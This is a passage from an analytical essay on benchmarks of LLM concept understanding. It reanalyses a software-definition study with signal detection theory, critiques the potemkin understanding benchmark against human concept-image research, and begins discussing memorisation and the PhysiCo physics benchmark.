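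| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 94.4% | 98.7% |

GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected about 90% of everything it saw. An evaluator who had shown it only falsified definitions would have thought it an excellent judge. (The published counts for GPT-5 Nano cover only 4,355 of the 4,618 falsified definitions. Depending on the missing answers, its rejection rate could be anywhere from 84% to 90%.)

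The researchers also read 200 explanations per model, divided evenly between true and falsified definitions and between right and wrong verdicts. For five of the models, 86% to 98% of the sampled explanations for rejecting a true definition misread it or invented a fault. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 62% of these explanations made an accurate criticism but held the definition to a stricter standard than the vocabulary does. If those cases counted as acceptances, the model's acceptance rate would rise from 33% to about 75%, level with Opus. The 62% is based on only 50 explanations, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 74%.

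Opus made the opposite mistake. In 62% of the sampled cases where it accepted a falsified definition, it identified the problem but treated it as acceptable. When the models rejected a falsified definition, they gave a sound reason in 88% to 100% of cases.

All six models missed 69 of the falsified definitions, and 62 of those were deletions. For example, the standard describes "standby redundancy" as the use of redundant elements "left inoperative until a failure occurs in a primary element", and the falsified version stopped at "occurs". GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted it, but restored the missing phrase without comment by explaining that the standby element takes over when the primary element fails. Opus did the same with "demand paging", a way of loading data into a computer's memory. The program had deleted "to main storage", and Opus explained that pages are loaded "into main memory".

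Ejaz and colleagues found 78 falsified definitions that both reasoning models accepted and at least one of the four models without reasoning rejected. They suggest that broad background knowledge can hide a gap that a more literal reader would see. The two examples fit this explanation, but the count of 78 adds little support for it. The models without reasoning rejected 62% to 84% of the *true* definitions, so at least one of them would be expected to reject any given false one.

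### Separating sensitivity from bias

Psychologists' standard method for this problem is signal detection theory. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) give the formulas in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. The theory assumes that each definition produces some amount of evidence that it is correct, and that the judge says "yes" when this evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion. Correct definitions produce more evidence on average than incorrect ones, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. The position of the criterion determines the judge's bias.

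Here a hit is accepting a true definition and a false alarm is accepting a falsified one. If H and F are the rates of each, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell the two kinds apart. A positive c means a bias towards rejecting and a negative c a bias towards accepting. For three of the configurations, d′ works out as follows:

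- GPT-5.2 without reasoning: z(0.163) − z(0.038) = −0.98 + 1.77 = 0.79
- GPT-5.2 with reasoning: z(0.332) − z(0.039) = −0.43 + 1.76 = 1.33
- Opus 4.6: z(0.746) − z(0.370) = 0.66 + 0.33 = 0.99

Balanced accuracy is a simpler summary, the average of the acceptance rate for true definitions and the rejection rate for falsified ones. A program that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
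|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 68.8% | 0.99 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.1% | 1.28 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 64.7% | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 61.3% | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.2% | 0.65 | 1.09 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 56.3% | 0.79 | 1.38 |

So GPT-5.2 without reasoning is best at rejecting false definitions, Opus is best at accepting true ones and has the highest balanced accuracy, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning has the highest d′, though its lead over Gemini is within sampling error. An extreme criterion still lowers a model's balanced accuracy. If each model kept its d′ but had a neutral criterion, GPT-5.2 with reasoning would be right about 75% of the time on both true and false definitions, and Opus about 69%.

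The calculation also shows that reasoning helped GPT-5.2 distinguish true definitions from falsified ones, raising its d′ from 0.79 to 1.33. With reasoning, the model accepted twice the share of true definitions and still rejected 96% of falsified ones. Ejaz and colleagues instead conclude that reasoning does not consistently improve results, partly because the rejection rate did not change. GPT-5.2 is the only model they tested both with and without reasoning.

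I would not put much weight on the order of Opus and GPT-5.2, however.

 

Stanislaw and Todorov warn that d′ is unaffected by response bias only if both distributions are normal and equally spread, which can't be checked from yes-or-no answers. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested this assumption by measuring how well models separate their own correct answers from incorrect ones, and it failed for every model. The ratio of the two spreads, which should be 1, was between 0.52 and 0.84. If the ratio were about 0.77 for definitions, the results for Opus and for GPT-5.2 with reasoning would be consistent with equal sensitivity and different criteria. If it were lower, Opus would be more sensitive.

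With only 30 true and 30 falsified definitions, the d′ of 1.33 would have a margin of error of about ±0.9. A test this small may also produce no false alarms, and d′ can't then be computed because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to every count before computing the rates, as *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) did for models' refusals.

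Someone who wants to use a model as a proofreader also needs the raw rates and an estimate of how many errors there are. Suppose a glossary has 1,000 definitions and 50 are wrong. At the rates above, GPT-5.2 without reasoning would flag 48 of the wrong definitions and 795 of the right ones, so about 6% of its flags would be correct. Opus would catch only 31 or 32 of the errors, but about 12% of its flags would be correct.

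### Do the errors show a lack of understanding?

Ejaz and colleagues conclude that the models do not understand software terminology at an expert level. They think models know the terms but have only a superficial grasp of how the concepts relate, because training to predict the next word rewards learning which words occur together. Their best evidence is that the models invented faults, since a strict criterion alone does not explain why a model misreads a definition. But several features of the test could have produced many of the same errors.

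The most serious problem is that the published prompt template has no place for the term being defined. It contains only the question "Is this technical definition correct?", the definition, and an instruction to answer True or False and explain. Unless the researchers included the term in the definition's text, which they do not describe doing, the model had to guess what was being defined. For example, one of the standard's four definitions of "host machine" is "computer used to emulate another computer", and nobody can judge whether that is correct without knowing the term. The coders' category for bad reasoning included explanations based on entirely the wrong concept, which is the kind of explanation a wrong guess would produce.

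Some of the shortened definitions are probably still acceptable, because a deletion makes a definition wrong only if it changes which cases count. The standard defines a subsystem as a "secondary or subordinate system within a larger system". Deleting the last four words loses almost nothing, because a subordinate system is already part of something larger. The previous section defined a Nash equilibrium as "a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by switching alone". A game theorist would still accept this definition without "one for each player". Without "alone", however, it could be read as allowing the players to switch together, and then (Up, Left) would no longer qualify, because both players gain by moving to (Down, Right).

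The results put a rough limit on how many deletions were harmless. GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted 33.2% of true definitions and 6.1% of shortened ones. If it accepted harmlessly shortened definitions as often as true ones, at most 18% of the deletions could be harmless. Even if only 10% were, removing them would raise its d′ from 1.33 to about 1.6, but Opus's only from 0.99 to about 1.06.

The standard's wording is also not the only correct one. IALA's *Standby redundancy*, an entry in an international dictionary of marine navigation aids, credits the IEEE with a definition that says explicitly that the backup "is switched on" when the primary means fails. A reader who knew that version could fault the software standard for leaving this out. ISO/IEC/IEEE list five definitions of "system". One is a "combination of interacting elements organized to achieve one or more stated purposes", and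 another is a "set of interrelated or interacting elements", so a definition can omit purpose and still match the standard. A third is a "product of an acquisition process that is delivered to the user". Many engineers would reject that one if they saw it without the other four, even if they were told which term it defined.

Ejaz and colleagues reply that other glossaries generally do not conflict with the standard, and that they saw no sign of models preferring another source. This addresses the concern about rival definitions better than the one about strictness. A "correct" definition can mean one that is true of the term, or one that includes every condition needed to exclude everything else. The standard's opening clause on scope says that a restricted application might need a more specific definition. A strict reader can therefore find something missing from many of its entries, and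 GPT-5.2's accurate criticisms suggest that this often happened.

Asking for an explanation may have led the model to reject more definitions. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject code that meets its requirements, and do so more often when the prompt also asks for explanations and corrections. The answer words may matter too. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) took questions about legal texts with two labelled options, such as "valid" or "void", and reworded them as yes-or-no questions. In English, answers equivalent to "no" rose by 31% to 203% across five models. When the question asked whether the model *disagreed*, "no" still became more common for four of the five, although it now meant the opposite. These results may not carry over to the definition study, since Braun's models are older and the definition study used "True"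 and "False". But the definition study tried only one wording, so it can't show how much of the rejection came from the prompt.

Deletions may be hard for a different reason. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models were poor at detecting omitted text, especially when there were fewer omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes, explains that an omission leaves a judge nothing to point at. The strict models rejected 87% to 94% of definitions with deletions, but they also rejected most intact definitions, so the high rates don't show that they noticed what was missing. The difficulty is clearer in Opus, which accepted 74.6% of true definitions and 51.6% of shortened ones. Assuming that Opus accepted the originals of the shortened and swapped definitions equally often, its d′ was about 0.6 for deletions and 1.6 for swaps.

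The standby redundancy case is therefore stronger evidence that GPT-5.2 checks definitions poorly than that it doesn't know the subject, since it could hardly have supplied the missing phrase without knowing it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gives a more direct example of models answering poorly despite having the relevant information. He trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of open-weight models to detect whether negated statements were true. The classifiers had perfect or near-perfect accuracy for every model, yet several of the base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, answered poorly. Nobody has run this test on the six models in the definition study, so it shows only that a wrong verdict can have a cause other than lack of knowledge.

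Ejaz and colleagues acknowledge that they used one standard and one prompt, that other models might differ, as the behaviour of Opus suggests, and that human bias may have affected the coding of explanations. They also acknowledge that their original expectations rested on assumptions about training data, and that they have not tested their new theory. The models, they allow, may just have a general rejection bias, and the other patterns may have come from the researchers' own search for failures. The d′ values don't quite support that explanation, since all six models could tell true definitions from falsified ones to some extent. But the study had no human comparison, so it cannot show how far the models fall below an expert answering the same prompt.

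### Running a fairer test

Most of the repairs take little effort. The prompt should name the term and its field and explain what "correct" requires. For the game, the prompt could read: "Does this definition of a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium include every condition needed to pick out the equilibria of a game, and nothing false? It need not include anything else." Half the questions should ask whether the definition is *incorrect*, so that a model's preference for one answer word isn't mistaken for a judgement about the definitions.

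To help the model notice conditions missing from a definition, the evaluator can have it list the necessary conditions before it sees the definition, then look for each one. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) reduced the over-rejection of correct code with a similar prompt, which had the model extract the requirements and then check the code against each. With definitions, this changes what the test measures, because listing the conditions is nearly the same as writing the definition. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model notices gaps unprompted should also run the test without the list.

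If the model gives a rating from 1 to 6 instead of a yes or no, the evaluator can apply several criteria to the same answers. The evaluator counts only ratings of 6 as acceptance, then 5 and above, and so on, and plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each criterion. The area under the curve measures sensitivity without depending on any one criterion, and the curve's shape shows whether the equal-spread assumption holds.

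A tester can also show the model one true and one falsified definition and ask which is correct, so a general tendency to reject definitions doesn't affect the result. Under the assumptions behind d′, GPT-5.2 with reasoning would choose correctly about 83% of the time and Opus about 76%. The two definitions should be of different terms, and the prompt should name both. If they are two versions of the same definition, and the false one was made by deleting a phrase, a model can score perfectly by choosing the longer one.

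## Checking whether a correct definition comes with correct use

A model that defines a concept well may still misapply it. To find out how often this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether seven models could use 32 concepts, and counted each model's failures on the concepts it had defined correctly.

### The keystone argument

Mancoridis and colleagues propose that a few questions are enough to test whether a person understands a concept, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. They use functions to state this idea precisely.

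Take every piece of text that is relevant to a concept, and call this set *X*. For "haiku", *X* includes possible definitions as well as possible poems. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that assigns 1 to each text it treats as valid and 0 to each text it doesn't. One interpretation, *t*, is the true one. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people might have, so that everything in *H* except *t* is a human misunderstanding. A keystone is then a smallest possible set of texts *S* that exposes all of those misunderstandings:

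if *f* is in *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *t*.

Suppose people misunderstand haiku in just two ways. Some believe the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and others believe any three lines with 17 syllables in total make a haiku. The table shows which of four texts count as haiku under each interpretation.

| Interpretation | The definition "three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 6-6-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
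|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "5-8-5" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Any 17 syllables" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A model | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Among the people in the table, only those who understand haiku accept the definition, so the definition is a keystone by itself. The 5-7-5 poem is not, because someone who only counts to 17 syllables also accepts it. The 6-6-5 poem is not a keystone either, because someone who believes in 5-8-5 also rejects it, but for the wrong reason. The two poems together are a keystone, because only those who understand haiku accept the first and reject the second.

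The model in the last row passes both of these tests and then accepts a 5-8-5 poem. None of the people in the table would give that combination of answers. Mancoridis and colleagues call the misjudged poem a potemkin, after the sham Potemkin villages, and the model's condition "potemkin understanding".

The main result is that keystones are a valid test of models if the set of interpretations that models might have equals *H*. This condition is slightly stronger than necessary, because keystones would also work if models had only some of the misunderstandings that people have and no others.

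Some people may think an equilibrium is the outcome that suits both players best, and others that it requires two dominant strategies. In the two-player game, both misunderstandings lead to the wrong answer, "no", to the question "Is (Up, Left) an equilibrium?" If these are people's only misunderstandings, the question is a keystone. But a program that always picks the top-left cell would also pass it.

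To know that a set of questions is a keystone, one has to know which misunderstandings people have. Mancoridis and colleagues do not list these misunderstandings for any of their 32 concepts. They chose definitions as the keystone because they "have faith" that a person who can clearly define a haiku has understood it. In the conference version of the paper, the person must also give a few examples, but the test still uses only the definition.

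The framework also treats an interpretation as a fixed rule, so it can't account for slips. Under this framework, someone who knows the 5-7-5 rule but miscounts one line has the wrong interpretation of haiku. If people slip often, a correct definition isn't a keystone for them either, and a model that slips isn't doing anything unusual.

### The three use tasks

The benchmark covers 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the anacoluthon (a sudden break in grammatical structure). It also covers 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, and nine concepts from game theory, including all three that the example game depends on. The seven models wrote 224 definitions, of which about 211 were correct. The models then had to use each concept in three ways.

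In the classification task, the models labeled each example as a true or false instance of the concept. Each literary or game-theory concept had five true examples and five false ones. Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training data ended. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias.

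In the generation task, the models had to produce an example of the concept that met extra conditions. For each literary prompt, the researchers drew a theme, a rule of form and a required word at random from lists. For instance, the example might have to be about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity". A game-theory prompt might ask for a game in which only one player has a strictly dominant strategy. Each model made one attempt per concept.

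In the editing task, the models changed an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one. GPT-4o, for example, correctly described the haiku's 5-7-5 pattern and then had to complete a haiku whose first line was a blank followed by "man". Any fitting four-syllable phrase would have been correct, but its answer was wrong.

The edits for the biases were odder. In one item from Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, an online collection of individual answers to the benchmark, a woman is hurt that her husband won't try the cake she made. The model has to add a line of dialogue that makes it obvious she does *not* show the IKEA effect, the tendency to value something more because you made it yourself. GPT-4o had her complain that he doesn't value the things she puts time into. The markers were right to reject this line, because it is about how he values the cake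 rather than how she does. But it isn't clear that most people who can define the IKEA effect would do better.

### What the rates mean

The potemkin rate is the share of use questions that a model gets wrong on concepts it has defined correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate for classification, where guessing is right half the time, so a rate of 1 means the model did no better than guessing. The second column of figures shows the rate without the doubling.

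| Model | Classification rate | Classifications wrong | Generation rate | Editing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 33% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
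| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The conference version gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the other version gives 0.55, which matches the average of the seven models' rates. The standard errors are about 0.05 for classification and editing and 0.09 for generation, so many of the differences between models could be due to chance.

The caption describes these rates as the percentage of questions that the models answered incorrectly, which is true of generation and editing but not of classification. The models got 27.5% of classifications wrong, a lower error rate than on generation or editing, but a reader who takes the caption literally will conclude that they got 55% wrong and did worst on classification. The 0.55 can be read as the share of questions on which a model guesses, if it guesses by coin flip and knows the answers to the rest.

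One online critic made the opposite mistake. The critic suspected that the doubling was there to make the numbers look bigger and halved all three columns, which cut the failure rates for generation and editing from 40% to 20%. But according to the caption, the researchers doubled only the classification rate, so the 40% rates are correct. The results for individual subjects confirm this. For example, GPT-4o's generation rate in game theory is 0.78, which is seven failures in nine attempts. A doubled rate would have to be a multiple of two ninths, such as 0.67 or 0.89.

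The overall rates also hide large differences between subjects. These are the averages of the seven models' failure rates, with the doubling removed:

| Subject | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were good at recognising games and bad at producing them, while for the biases it was the other way round. The tasks themselves probably account for much of this reversal, which would be hard to explain if the models failed only because they didn't understand the concepts.

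Generating a game was hard because of the extra conditions. One prompt asked for a game with three actions per player, an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated payoffs. Another specified the probability with which a player had to choose an action in the mixed-strategy equilibrium. A model fails such a task if it gets a single number wrong, which it can easily do even if it knows what an equilibrium is. Gemini and Qwen2-VL failed every time they tried to generate a game. The literary tasks had conditions such as using no adjectives or no pronouns. Mancoridis and colleagues had the markers assess whether each answer met the conditions, so a model could presumably write a good analogy and fail because it contained an adjective.

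Programs marked the games, and at least one mark looks wrong. In an item that Stanford AIMS Lab reproduces, John and Alexa are going on a date and can each dress up or dress down. The model has to make the game symmetric, meaning that the payoffs depend on what the players do and not on who they are. The only asymmetry in the original game is that when both dress up, John gets 2 and Alexa gets −3. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2-VL returned those payoffs unchanged, so the program was right to fail them. Gemini gave both players 2 when they dress up, 5 when they dress down and −10 when they dress differently. That game is symmetric, but the program failed it too. It passed GPT-4o's answer, which differed from Gemini's only in giving both players 3 instead of 2 when they dress up.

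One doubtful mark doesn't show how many others there are. But it matters more than it would outside game theory, because game theory supplied 630 of the 791 marks for editing, so the overall editing rate is mostly a result about nine game theory concepts.

For the biases, the labels are the weak point. Whether an anonymous Reddit writer is catastrophising is partly a matter of opinion, and psychologists will sometimes disagree. Suppose each psychologist labels 80% of posts correctly, independently of the others. The majority of three would then be right about 90% of the time. A fourth, equally accurate psychologist would disagree with the majority on 26% of the posts, a potemkin rate of 0.52. The models averaged 0.69. The 80% is only a guess, but the calculation shows that a high rate on this task need not mean much. It would help to know how often one of the three psychologists disagreed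 with the other two, since that is a rough measure of how people do on the task.

### Adding use questions to the keystone

Mancoridis and colleagues expected the objection that asking for a single definition is not enough. They note that we might not believe a student understands the quadratic formula until we have seen them apply it a few times. They therefore simulated larger keystones, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it then answered ten more classification questions correctly.

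In the conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues, the models understood 19% of concepts by this standard with the definition alone, and 40% with four added questions. This analysis excluded models that did no better than chance. The researchers call the improvement modest and conclude that larger keystones do not solve the problem.

Ten correct answers in a row is a strict standard, though. If a model's answers are independent, it needs to be 91% accurate on each question to meet that standard 40% of the time. A model that matched the overall accuracy of 72.5% on every concept would meet it only 4% of the time, so even 19% is higher than one might expect. The models were probably nearly perfect on some concepts and poor on others. If so, a few use questions help to tell which is which, and it is encouraging that four of them doubled the success rate. An evaluator with limited time would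 do better to ask these than to ask more questions about meaning.

### Why the potemkin rate is close to a plain error rate

The models in this benchmark defined almost every concept correctly, so the potemkin rate hardly measures a relation between defining a concept and using it, although the phrase "on concepts it has defined correctly" suggests that it does.

In generation, the models failed 40% of the tasks that followed a correct definition. Only about 13 of the 224 tasks followed a wrong one. The failure rate on all the tasks would be 43% if the models failed all 13 and 38% if they passed them all. Counting failures without checking the definitions would therefore have given nearly the same rate. For GPT-4o the two rates are apparently identical. Its generation rates come to three failures in 12 concepts, seven in nine and two in 11, which accounts for all 32 concepts, so it seems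 to have defined every one correctly.

This doesn't undermine the finding that models often fail to use concepts they can define. About 84 failed generations followed correct definitions, which is enough to show that a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use.

The benchmark can't show whether a correct definition makes correct use more likely, which is what an evaluator usually wants to know. That requires comparing use after correct definitions with use after wrong ones. With only 13 wrong definitions and one attempt at generation for each, the failure rate after a wrong definition has a margin of error of roughly ±27 percentage points. The data could barely distinguish a failure rate of 60%, which would mean the definitions were quite informative, from one of 40%, which would mean they were useless.

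To detect a difference between 40% and 60% reliably, an evaluator would need about 100 wrong definitions and 100 right ones. At the error rate in this study, collecting 100 wrong definitions would take about 1,700 attempts. Harder concepts, such as specialist terms or ordinary words to which a document gives a special meaning, should produce enough wrong definitions in far fewer attempts. The evaluator then has to compare right and wrong definitions from the same model, preferably of similarly obscure terms. Otherwise the comparison may only show that some models are better overall, or that some concepts are easier both to define and to use.

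### Whether people who can define a concept can use it

Mancoridis and colleagues say that the failures they found cannot be reconciled with any answer a person would give. They recruited people to write and label examples but gave no one the test itself, so we can't compare the models' 27.5% and 40% with a human score.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" addresses the objection that its use tasks might be too hard for people as well. It reports that many of the failures examined were mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Some of the examples are convincing. GPT-4o explained that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then gave an impossible length for the missing side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, where any length between 5 and 9 would work. It also explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then paired "soft" with "out"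 when completing a poem, although it recognised when asked that the words don't rhyme.

It is hard to imagine a person doing that, but the researchers chose the examples in the appendix to illustrate mistakes that people typically avoid, so the examples don't show what share of the failures were like that. The triangle rule also isn't among the 32 concepts. The fair comparison is with all people who can define the concept, not just people who understand it, because the benchmark selects models that can define it.

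Mathematics teachers have for decades studied people who can define a concept correctly but fail to use it correctly. They distinguish the concept's definition from a person's "concept image", a term David Tall and Shlomo Vinner introduced in 1981 for all the pictures, examples and procedures the person associates with the concept. A student may give a correct definition and still answer questions using an image that conflicts with it.

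Stevens, in *Concept Image*, describes a 1989 study by Vinner and Tommy Dreyfus of 271 college students and 36 junior high school teachers. On the modern definition, a function assigns to every element of one set exactly one element of another. This definition doesn't require a formula or an unbroken graph. Yet some people who gave it correctly did not use it to answer the questionnaire. Some respondents said that something was not a function because its graph had a break in it, or because it followed different rules in different places. When asked for a function whose values are all equal to each other, some gave *y* = *x*, whose values are equal to its inputs.

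Vinner and Dreyfus called this compartmentalisation, because the person holds both the definition and the image without noticing that they conflict. It was less common among students taking more advanced mathematics. *Different views*, an article in a Nordic journal of mathematics education, reports that many other studies have also found considerable discrepancies between students' definitions of a function and the images they use.

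Edwards and Ward (2004), in *Surprises from Mathematics Education Research*, describe students who could state or explain a definition correctly but didn't always follow it. A student they call Stephanie could explain her textbook's definition of an infinite decimal, and she used it to show why 0.333… equals one third. But with the definition in front of her, she denied that 0.999… equals 1, because dividing 1 by 3 gives 0.333… while dividing 1 by 1 doesn't give 0.999…. Another student, Jesse, gave an acceptable definition of continuity and repeatedly said that by this definition the absolute value function should be continuous at zero. He still decided that it wasn't, because he remembered from an earlier course that something was different about that function.

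Ward, a mathematician, suspected that the everyday meanings of words such as "limit" and "continuity" were misleading students. He bet Edwards that students would have less trouble, or at least different trouble, in abstract algebra, where the words have fewer everyday associations, but he lost the bet. Ward and Edwards interviewed eight of the 14 students in Ward's own course twice each, for an hour at a time, and kept the written definitions available throughout. One task used a new operation, the multiplication of cosets, which are certain subsets of a group. Two students treated it like multiplying two brackets in school algebra, and a third wondered whether it meant putting the two sets together.

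The closest human parallel to the benchmark comes from a teacher, Prevost, whom Edwards and Ward quote. Nearly all the high-school students repeating a geometry course could "parrot" the definitions from the year before. But when Prevost showed them a square whose sides weren't parallel to the edges of the paper, they called it "a diamond, perhaps, but not a square". The benchmark counts the same combination of a correct definition and a wrong classification as a potemkin in a model.

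So definitions are not keystones for people, at least in mathematics. This weakens the claim that the models' answers were unlike anything a person would give. The keystone framework can still hold, because it requires human misunderstandings to be few and predictable and doesn't require people who can define a concept to be able to use it. The geometry students made systematic mistakes because they went by what squares look like in textbooks. A teacher who knows this can predict that they will accept every upright square and reject every tilted one, and can repair the test by adding a tilted square to the keystone.

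The next question is whether models' mistakes are equally predictable. A model that accepts every poem with 17 syllables as a haiku and rejects the rest has a misunderstanding that a teacher would recognise and could identify with one more question. But if a model's mistakes follow no rule, no short list of questions will be enough to find them. An evaluator could check for a rule by listing the likely misunderstandings of a concept in advance, working out how someone with each one would answer the use questions, and seeing whether any of them fits the model's answers. The potemkin rate can't answer this question because it counts both kinds of mistake in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues took a different approach and tested whether models agree with their own examples.

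The studies of students also don't show that people do as badly as the models did. Edwards and Ward chose definitions and tasks that they expected to be difficult and to conflict with the students' images, and they reported cases, not rates. Limits and cosets are also harder concepts than haiku. The only relevant count in Stevens comes from Tall and Vinner's study of limits, in which only four of 70 students gave a correct formal definition and three of those four then applied it correctly. That suggests that people do better than the models, but four students are a very small sample. The studies show that the gap exists in people, but they don't measure how large it is for the concepts in the benchmark.

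A departure from a definition is not always a misunderstanding. Asghari, looking back on Edwards and Ward's study in 2026, gives the example of a circle. A mathematician treats a circle as a disc when asked what fraction of it is shaded, but as a curve, which is its formal definition, when asked at how many points a line crosses it. "Paradox" and "analogy" also have loose everyday senses, and a model that calls a merely surprising statement a paradox may be using one of them. The evaluator can prevent this by asking whether the example meets the technical definition.

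A human baseline would be fairly easy to collect. The evaluator asks a few dozen people to define each concept from memory, keeps those who get it right, and gives them the same use tasks as the models, with the same extra conditions and required format. The markers should not know which answers came from people. The models' 71% failure rate in generating games is weak evidence of poor understanding if people who can define strict dominance also fail most attempts to produce a game with nine outcomes and no repeated payoffs, but good evidence if those people fail only one time in 20.

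### Results for newer models

All seven models are old by the standards of late 2026. The best current models solve a four-cell game easily, so their rates are almost certainly lower, at least in game theory. But nobody seems to have published their results on the benchmark.

The collection by Stanford AIMS Lab lists an overall score for each of 11 models, the newest of which are from early 2025, but these scores should not be used to rank the models. The collection has 4,023 items, but only 15% of the possible model-item pairs have an answer, and the scores mix definition and use tasks with tests of self-agreement. OpenAI's o3-mini has the highest score at 98.6%, followed by GPT-4.5 at 97.0%, and GPT-4o has the lowest at 70.7%. In the original study, o3-mini was not tested on the definition, classification, generation or editing tasks, so its score probably measures only how often it agreed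 with its own examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest failure rates on generation and editing of the seven models tested, yet it has the second-lowest score in the collection, below Mistral 7B, a much smaller model.

The original results contain one hint about how newer models might perform. DeepSeek-R1 was the only one of the seven models trained to reason at length before answering, and it comes from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3. In game theory, R1 got 9% of classifications wrong and V3 got 23.5% wrong, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This makes sense, since a model can work out step by step whether a cell is an equilibrium. But across all three subjects, R1 failed 52% of the edits and V3 failed 36%. Reasoning therefore did not close the gap between definition and use in general, though it is hard to know how much of the difference is real when some marks are as doubtful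 as the one for the symmetric game.

Mancoridis and colleagues published their data, so anyone who needs a current figure can run the benchmark. The game-theory tasks are the easiest to repeat because programs mark the generated and edited games, but someone should read a sample of the failures before trusting the rate. The literary items need replacing, because the competition poems were new to the models of 2025 but newer models may well have seen them in training, perhaps along with the answers.

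## Separating remembered wording from grasp of the concept

A model that correctly defines a Nash equilibrium may have derived the definition from other facts about games, or it may have reproduced one of the many textbook versions in its training text, and the answer can be identical either way. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the general problem of training text that contains the test questions or their answers.

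A game theorist can know a definition by heart and also understand the concept well enough to use it. Proof that a model has memorised a definition therefore shows only that reciting it is no evidence of understanding. The model may still understand the concept. Nwadike and colleagues reserve the word "memorisation" for near-exact reproduction and warn against applying it to every correct recall.

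To tell remembered wording from a grasp of the concept, an evaluator needs questions on which the two lead to different results. A model that has only memorized the wording should do well when a question resembles the training text and badly when the phrasing, the concept's name or the presentation changes. If the model grasps the concept, its score should drop only because the change makes the question harder, for instance by making it longer. Most disputes about the results are over how much harder the change makes the question.

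Recall can also be measured directly. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of the words of existing riddles and compared their continuations with the originals. The models that completed more riddles nearly word for word also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This suggests that the models retrieved answers from memory, but stronger models tend both to remember more text and to solve more problems, so a correlation across nine models isn't enough to show it. The method also works less well for definitions than for riddles, because anyone who knows the subject will continue "A combination of strategies, one for each" much as the textbook does. Reproducing an unusual example or phrase from the source is better evidence of copying.

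### PhysiCo: the same concepts in words and in grids

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) changed the presentation completely. Emily Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that repeats words according to their correlations without understanding them. To test for this, the 2025 paper introduced PhysiCo, a benchmark of 52 high-school physics concepts, such as gravity, inertia and buoyancy. Like the potemkin benchmark, it pairs definitions with uses.

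The verbal part had two main tasks. In one, a model read a Wikipedia definition with the concept's name and giveaways such as "Isaac Newton" masked, then chose the concept from four options. In the other, it described the concept and gave examples. Human markers failed any description that contained a factual error or an unsuitable example.

The second part used pairs of coloured grids that showed a scene before and after a change, such as an apple hanging from a tree and then lying on the ground. In each puzzle, the model was given three pairs and chose which of four concepts they illustrated. Five annotators drew the grids for 400 puzzles. The researchers took another 200 from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose puzzles require inferring a rule from a few example grids, and labelled them with the physical concepts they brought to mind.

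| | Masked definitions | Written descriptions | Drawn grids, 27 concepts | Drawn grids, 25 concepts | ARC grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97.3% | 100% | 26.5% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 | 95.0% | 100% | 41.3% | 28.2% | 38.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.5% | 100% | 23.5% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o, grids as images | – | – | 52.3% | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| o1, grids as images | – | – | 53.0% | 42.5% | 34.5% |
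| o3-mini | – | – | 46.0% | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 41.5% | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| People | – | – | 92.0% | 89.5% | 77.8% |
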